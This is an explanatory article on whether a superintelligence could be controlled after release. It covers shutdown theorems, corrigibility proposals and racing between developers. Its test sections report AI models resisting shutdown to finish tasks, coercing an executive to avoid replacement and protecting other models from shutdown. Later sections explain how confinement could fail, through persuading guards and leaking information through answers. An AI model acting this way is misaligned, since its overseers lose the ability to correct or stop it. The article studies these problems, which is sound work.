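# Whether a Superintelligence Could Be Controlled After Release, and How the Race Between Developers Affects Containment

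## What control, release and winning the race mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about whether people could still control it once it could act in the world. Some argue that no one could switch it off, confine it or direct it, while others reject one or more steps of that argument. Researchers also disagree about how competition affects control, which may depend on whether one developer is far ahead, several are level, or all of them stop.

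### Superintelligence and AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, described a superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase quoted in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence has to beat large groups of experts. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine must do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the specialists from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A program such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one board game, doesn't count. A superintelligence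 would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since it would still face the limits of physics and computation.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Most writers treat it as the stage before superintelligence, but they disagree about which humans it must match. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets a higher standard. It defines full AGI as a single system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially everything. Aguirre concedes that no single human meets that standard, so his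 AGI is close to what others would already call superintelligence.

As of December 2026, the best systems are roughly at the lower of these thresholds. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model likely marks the onset of AGI, by which the company means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). AI systems have also proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and have found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues list both among recent results.

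### Control

Control is the ability of people to understand, direct, limit, overrule and shut down a system, whatever the system wants. The list follows Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* (2025), which breaks "meaningful human control" into five abilities:

- Comprehension: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it keeps to.
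- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can stop it altogether.

An operator can have some of these without the others. For example, an operator who has a working off switch but doesn't understand the system can stop it at any time, but may not know when to. Aguirre argues that the full set is essentially unattainable for a superintelligence.

In this literature, a system "wants" an outcome, or has it as a goal, if its actions reliably push towards that outcome. This implies nothing about whether the system has inner experience. A goal may come from training or a user's instructions, or it may arise in the system with only an indirect link to either.

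Containment, which means limiting what a system can reach or affect, is one part of control. Laws and company policies often treat control and oversight as the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation and prevent a failure, while oversight mostly comes afterwards, when people detect a failure and repair it or penalise someone for it. One of their examples of control without a human in the loop is an automated fuel injector pump. It runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but it doesn't need supervision because engineers can write down all of its limits in advance. Where nobody can do that, somebody has to judge in real time what the system may do. This is much harder, and a general-purpose AI requires it constantly.

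Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think the discussion starts in the wrong place. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, what matters is whether people can still get food, shelter and company, and controlling AI is only one possible means to that. Humanity might therefore keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, or lose that control to disruption from systems far below superintelligence, even if no AI takes over. The researchers also treat control as a matter of degree, which depends on who is supposed to have it and over what. Their definition is broader than Aguirre's, which is the one used in the argument about whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

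Loss of control, in that narrower sense, means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. An AI that causes this is a rogue AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls loss of control active when AI systems themselves circumvent or oppose human oversight, and singles out cases where they do so to gain autonomy or power.

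### Alignment, and two ways to make a system safe

Alignment means that a system's goals fit what people want. Control should work even if those goals are wrong, just as a secure cell contains a hostile prisoner. A system can be aligned without being controlled, like an employee who shares the firm's aims but whom nobody can dismiss. The forum post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* suggests that if tools of control stop working on systems far more capable than people, the best remaining outcome may be a world of aligned AIs that nobody really controls.

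"What people want" depends on which people are meant. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre distinguishes a loyal system, which obeys its user, from a sovereign one, which acts on its own judgement for the good of humanity. Other systems fall between the two, mostly obeying but refusing to break the law or harm others. He also separates acting in line with people's wishes from caring about them. An employee can follow every order without being committed to the organisation's mission, and watching them work would not show whether they are committed to it.

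*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a related scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows its instructions literally, which Yampolskiy considers unsafe because it can cause harm that nobody asked for. Under delegated control, the system acts on its own beliefs about what people would approve of, without waiting for a command. If people delegate everything, they have already lost control, even if things turn out well.

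Bostrom sorted the proposed control methods into two families, which Alfonseca and colleagues list in a table. Capability control limits what the system can do. It includes boxing (confining the system physically or restricting its channels of information), stunting (running it on inferior hardware or data), tripwires that shut it down automatically when it becomes too dangerous, and incentives that make it depend on rewards from humans. Motivation selection shapes what the system is trying to do. A developer might program ethical rules directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or teach the system to stay within a narrow set of constraints, which Bostrom called domesticity. Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for working out better moral rules than its makers could write. Augmentation makes something already benign, such as a human brain, more intelligent.

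Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. It is a motivational method, but its purpose is to keep people in control. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents it as a more modest target than encoding the whole of human morality. Developers could get a corrigible system's goals somewhat wrong and still fix them later.

Capability control makes a superintelligence less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues give the extreme case of a superintelligence inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Isolating it completely would give up the enormous benefits that were the reason to build it, so developers have a continuing reason to loosen the restrictions.

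### Release as a scale

Release is any step that lets a system act outside a sealed test environment. Escape is when a system gets out without the developer deciding to release it, whether because someone steals it or because it copies itself. In the more serious cases, the model's weights get out. These are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

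| Step | What the system can reach | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing | The test machines, and the staff who read its output | The system and everything it did on those machines, though not what staff have read |
| Internal use | The company's own code, files and employees | The system; its past work only where staff can trace it |
| Internet access | Any service or person it can contact online | The connection and the system, but not messages it has sent or code it has placed elsewhere |
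| Public service | All users, and whatever software they connect to it | Everyone's access at once, but not what users have already done with its output |
| Published or stolen weights | Whatever the new holders give it | Its own service only; other holders can keep running and altering their copies |
| Self-made copies | Any machine on which it can install itself | Only the copies that the developer can find and has the means to stop |

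At every stage of release up to and including public service, the developer can withdraw the system but cannot undo all of its effects. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer withdraw the system either, because people or programs can copy a digital AI exactly, including its memory, and run the copy on any sufficiently powerful computer, as Genewein and colleagues emphasise. A leaked model is therefore as good as the original, and it may be less restrained. Manheim and Homewood point out that someone who retrains a model can reverse the safety measures its developer trained into it.

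The public-service step is harder to reverse than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If hospitals and power grids had come to depend on a company's model, the company would still be technically able to switch it off, but it might not dare to.

A model that no customer can use can still count as released under the definition above. One example is a model that the developer's engineers run only on their own code, but that can browse the web, install software and send requests to outside servers. The company has not released it in the ordinary commercial sense, but it can act on machines the company doesn't own, and a message or piece of code it leaves there will survive its shutdown. Restricting it to reading web pages would limit what it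 can send out but not prevent it from sending anything, because every request for a page also carries some information out.

Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so on this definition a developer may release a system long before announcing it. That seems right, even though it makes release common. The company still holds the only copy of the weights, so the case sits low on the scale, and it differs from public service mainly in how many people can give the system work. Under this definition, safety tests that a company runs between internal use and public launch come after release. Without an internet connection, the same model would more or less fall below the threshold for release. Its output would then get out only when a person carried it, though that would include shipping a product that contains code the model wrote.

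### The premises about control

The case that people could not control a superintelligence after release rests on five claims.

1. A superintelligence would resist shutdown. Very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and to gain resources, a thesis that goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
2. Isolation would fail. A superintelligence that people use at all would find a way to act beyond its confinement, through the hardware, the software or the people around it.
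3. No general test could certify it safe. No procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
4. Nobody could recall copies that had spread.
5. Even a willing system would outrun its overseers, because it would think too fast, and in too complex a way, for people to direct it meaningfully.

These claims do not all depend on one another. The claim about shutdown concerns a system's motive to escape control, and the claims about isolation and copies concern its opportunity. If isolation fails, developers can choose only whether to build the system, not whether to release it. The claim about testing concerns what anyone could know beforehand, and would hold even for a harmless system. The claim about willing systems does not assume hostility, so it would still need an answer even if a well-trained superintelligence accepted shutdown gladly.

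### The premises about the race

The race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build AGI and then superintelligence first. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next one. In the plainest sense, the winner is whoever gets there first, but people who want to win usually want more than to be first. Rendall and colleagues describe a belief that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton, and the agency could be a state, a group or an AI.

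A developer could build superintelligence first and still not win the race, because it might lose control of the system. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escapes human control might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre expects the first developer to control the system only briefly, if at all.

Four further claims concern the race.

6. A lead could be decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination.
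7. The number of developers matters. Whether every superintelligence stays contained depends on how many groups are able to build one, and on how close together they are.
8. Racing lowers care. A developer that fears a rival will spend less time and effort on safety. How strong the pressure is depends on the winner's advantage, which in mathematical models of the race means how much better it is to win than to see a rival win safely.
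9. Developers and governments can stop the race before anyone wins, or else they cannot.

The ninth has two opposite versions, one for each side of the dispute. Those who think stopping is possible usually propose a moratorium, a halt to the development of superintelligence that developers agree on or impose on themselves. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments can block its development because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, takes a position in between. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040.

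## Whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off

If a superintelligence had no reason to stay on, people could switch it off however clever it was. Those who expect it to resist usually argue that its goals would give it a reason to stay on, even if it neither feared death nor was hostile to people.

### From goals to self-preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including self-preservation. It defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) built two general theses around this idea. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good or even sensible goals. The instrumental convergence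 thesis extends Omohundro's point about drives such as self-preservation to any sufficiently intelligent agent with one of a wide range of final goals.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument that a machine might resist being switched off as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes his longer version, in which a sufficiently intelligent robot told to fetch coffee understands that it will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes part of its task.

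Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The system pursues goals, and chooses actions by how well they serve those goals.
- It would achieve most possible goals better if it kept running.
- It knows this, and knows that people might switch it off.
- Nothing else it cares about outweighs the advantage of staying on.

If all four hold, the system will prevent its shutdown whenever it can do so cheaply enough.

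The premise about knowledge is false for many existing programs. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. A superintelligence, however, would presumably know that people could try to shut it down.

Some mathematics supports the premise that most goals favour staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent in a small artificial world. The agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a permanent off state. Because only the rooms leave it further choices, most of the goals it might have favour entering one. For example, if shutdown is one of four places where the agent could end up for good, and each is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest,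 a patient agent chooses shutdown for only a quarter of its possible goals. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

Developers don't pick goals at random, though. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained systems, and Thorstad (2026) reconstructs their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that training determines how a system behaves in the situations it meets during training, and that every goal consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. When the system enters a new situation, any goal that favours shutdown can be altered by swapping the value of being off with the value of some other state to which the system can keep returning. The new goal fits the training equally well and, if the system is patient enough, favours staying on. If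 there are many such states, the goals that favour shutdown are a small minority.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because training teaches general features such as what theft is. This is a good objection. Without the assumption, the theorem shows that training could leave a system averse to shutdown, but gives little indication of how often it would.

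In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires but finds more modest effects. Rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their existing desires. These biases make some choices more likely but don't guarantee them.

### What the argument takes for granted

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected in 2015 that the fear rests on a false analogy with living things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the objection as the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. The paper contrasts this with Omohundro's argument that even a robot completely indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from reaching its goal. Russell's coffee robot would resist for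 this reason, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself. LeCun is right that machines need not inherit an animal's instincts, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on them.

The argument that a superintelligence would resist being switched off depends on its goals lasting. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee has no reason to keep itself running once the coffee arrives. A system that only wants to answer one question has little reason to stay on, so it would avoid interruption if that were easy but not if it were hard. A system that wants to maximise a company's profits for ever always has more to gain by staying on. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with open-ended goals that carry over from one task to the next, whereas current chatbots mostly take their goals from their latest instruction. The usual answer is that developers want systems that can run long projects,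 and that systems do better at these if they plan ahead and remove obstacles. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about what companies will build and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

Thorstad finds another gap in the premise that nothing outweighs staying on. A system may have many goals at once, and respect for human wishes could be among them. Even if staying on helps with one goal, it may not serve the whole set. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would badly damage many goals, so the argument needs further assumptions to show that a system would resist shutdown in order to carry on with something that catastrophic.

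This second point is about extinction, but people could lose control of a system without dying out. A system that cared a good deal about people might still refuse to stop because it thought they were making a mistake.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple model of that situation. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

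- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if its value to them, U, is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by zero. If the robot doesn't wait, it can get at most max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching itself off. Waiting is never worth less than this, because the human can block the action whenever U is negative, while the robot has to make one choice for all cases.

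Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, since the human would block the action in the bad case. A robot that cares only about the human's interests would therefore want to keep its off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is less than 4 once e exceeds one third, and the robot then serves her better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

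The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more certain of what people want. In the table, U has the same two possible values throughout, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate above which the robot does better not to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
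| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a human who gets one decision in a hundred wrong is already too unreliable to consult, because the robot has less to learn from her, even though she is as competent as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

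Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by consulting someone whose choices track her interests. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As σ² falls, so does the gain from asking, and with a fallible human Δ can become negative. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

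Developers might try to keep the robot unsure on purpose, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants does its job worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between. In their model, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. They concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more about U and then decide for itself. This limits how well the model applies to a superintelligence, which could presumably learn a great deal about people without asking them.

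The game's larger assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. A developer who could reliably give a system that goal would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The game refutes the claim that every goal-directed machine must resist shutdown, but it gives no assurance that a machine with the wrong goals would allow it, which is when people most need the switch.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown theorems

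Corrigibility is meant to cover that case. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015, and Thorstad lists what they asked of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

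Accepting shutdown involves much more than obeying a stop command, because a system that always obeyed could still mislead its operators so that they never gave the order. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a system indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown or to repair a broken switch.

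Thornley narrows the task to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* contains three theorems about why this is hard.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to get it pressed. Most of the conditions are mild, such as the condition that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The most disputed condition is that the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

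This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of options, each short life can tie with at most one long life, since no two long lives are equally good. At most 6 of the 36 pairs are therefore ties, and the agent has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

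The third theorem concerns patient agents. Suppose that an agent would forgo discovering one fact today to discover several more next week, and that it would rather keep running than shut down. It would then also forgo today's fact to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to prevent the press. Long projects need patience, so an agent that is useful for them will also be harder to shut down.

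Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may drop it when told to, because being told changes what it prefers. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and a system that cared about harm would take that into account. A system that respected human wishes would distinguish between tampering with the button unprompted and tampering with it after being asked to stop, and so would violate the condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

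Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering but doubts that this would be enough. Tampering is a complicated concept, and developers can't yet look inside a trained system to check that its aversion is strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation. Much of the disagreement is about how well training works. Thorstad's example of the dog is reassuring partly because people have thousands of years of experience with dogs.

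### Incomplete preferences and their critics

Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition abbreviated to POST. The agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either becomes. People's preferences have smaller gaps of this kind. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

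In one of Thornley's examples, an agent's goal is to make money. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 90% chance that people shut it down early, when it has made $1, and a 10% chance that it runs longer and makes $3, so its expected earnings are $1.20. Blocking the button costs $1 but cuts the chance of early shutdown to 10%, which raises expected earnings to $1.80. An agent that simply maximises expected earnings therefore blocks the button. Thornley wants an agent that compares outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Such an agent leaves the button alone, because doing so earns $1 instead of nothing if shutdown comes early, and $3 instead of $2 if it comes late.

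The main attraction is that this reasoning works just as well if the agent wants paperclips instead of money, so developers wouldn't need to get its other goals right. Thornley expects the condition to be easier to train than full alignment because it is simple, and presents it as a third line of defence, after alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, and Thorstad reports that the agents got close to the best possible scores.

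Some philosophers object that people can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by offering it a series of trades that lead it to pay for something it could have had for free. They add that a clever agent might notice this and fill in the gaps, which would bring back the original problem. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some decision theorists consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to build an agent that does it.

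Thorstad's objection is about usefulness. In one grid world the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained Thornley's way picks a length at random, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. It gets the maximum score for usefulness only because Cullen and colleagues compare its result with the best possible result for the length it chose.

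Thornley concedes that there is also a safety drawback. An agent that ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down would not be deterred from stealing by the prospect of shutdown. It would let people shut it down afterwards, and they could then retrain it. That may be acceptable for a money-making program, but a superintelligence might do irreversible damage before anyone shut it down.

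A more radical proposal is to give the system the goal of being shut down. One worry is that such a system would manipulate people into turning it off, perhaps by misbehaving. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who defend the proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), think this problem is not so serious. Conitzer raises another risk, that the system might create other powerful AIs before shutting down to make sure that it stayed off.

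### Tests on current models

Researchers have tested many language models for resistance to shutdown, at first with questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. A model's stated preferences are weak evidence of how it would act, so later researchers gave models tasks and then interrupted them.

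The best-known test of this kind comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that first published its results in 2025. In the fullest version, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

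Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced the rate to 67%, and telling it that this instruction took priority over all others reduced it to 2%. In February 2026 Palisade repeated the test with a model controlling a physical robot. In simulated trials of that set-up, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

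Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why models resisted shutdown and found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the prompt explained how to comply. The models also complied when told that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

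Palisade's researchers agree that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival instinct. How reassuring this is remains disputed. Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either, and a model that resists shutdown to finish a set of maths problems is behaving exactly as his argument predicts. But if a model takes its goals from its instructions, a clear enough instruction can put shutdown first. The danger is much greater if training gives future systems lasting goals of their own, which a sentence in the prompt might not override. An instruction about shutdown also covers only shutdown, and a system pursuing a goal may find it useful to take other unwanted steps that nobody thought to forbid.

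Some results fit the task explanation less well. In experiments by Anthropic in 2025, models learned from fictional company emails that an executive was about to replace them, and most tried to coerce the executive into stopping the replacement. Most still did so when they had no assigned goal and the emails stated that the replacement had the same goals. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the causes were a mix of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned a human pattern of protecting others, or a general aversion to harming other agents.

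Any such test is ambiguous because a model that ignores a command to stop may be resisting its operator, or it may suspect that the command is fake, and a good agent should ignore fake commands. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving models a way to check a digital signature on each request. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut them off at random points, inserted a shutdown request and recorded the response. The recordings came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points per task gave 63,000 trials.

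Most models complied nearly every time. Failure rates averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the real sessions. Most rates rose without the signature check, some steeply. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, where the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop when asked, signature check available | Did not stop when asked, no check | Stopped for a planted fake request, no check |
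|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, from Anthropic, went from ignoring almost a quarter of genuine requests to ignoring none, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was distrust of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine requests without a check, but it also obeyed most of the fakes. This is a security risk, because anyone could switch the model off by leaving a note in a file.

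Distrust doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures on the real developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was almost used up and ordered to stop, but it took the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The model gave no reason in about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

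Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The real developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as genuine use at 0.81, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The low failure rate on the real sessions is therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test.

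All the goals in these trials came from the task at hand, so the results don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired a misaligned goal in training. The trials also begin only after someone has asked the model to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant, as would one that behaved well only until its release.

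## Whether a superintelligence could be kept isolated

A superintelligence that resisted shutdown would be much less dangerous if it could not affect anything outside its own machine. The oldest containment proposal is therefore to seal the system off, ask it questions and use only the answers. This is meant to work even if the system has bad goals, because it could not act on them.

### Confinement and the people who guard it

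The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

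At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the guards. A guard who takes a day to consider a request gives the prisoner more than 2,700 years to prepare the next one. No guard could out-think such a prisoner, but whether the prisoner gets out depends on what the guards let through and whether they act on it.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether a person guarding a superintelligence could be persuaded to release it. Some people had told him they would never let one out, so he offered to play the superintelligence against them. In each game, he talked by text for at least two hours with one person, who played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to stay engaged but could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours. The first two gatekeepers let him out.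 He later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

Yudkowsky's five games prove little, because he kept the conversations secret and nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a real guard. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that opening an imaginary box would hurt nobody. His two losses are no more informative, since a superintelligence might succeed where he failed. His wins do suggest that people who are certain they won't give in can be wrong. A real operator could take precautions that the game left out, such as requiring several people to agree before the box is opened, or giving the guards no means of opening it.

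Larger experiments now measure how well AI systems change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared the results with control groups. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26 points. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

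Breaking a security rule is a much bigger step than changing one's view on a policy, and the participants, unlike trained guards, had no reason to resist persuasion. But the finding about factual claims is a problem for keeping a superintelligence isolated, because its whole purpose would be to supply information that its guards don't have.

### Oracles and the use of their answers

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the proposal in detail in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They used the term "oracle" for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, Bostrom argues in a later book that even limiting a system to a minimal channel of communication cannot fully guarantee safety.

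An oracle, meaning a superintelligence that only answers questions, is useless unless people act on its answers, and once they do, it affects the world through the answers it chooses. One yes-or-no answer lets it choose between two courses of action, and twenty give it about a million combinations to choose from.

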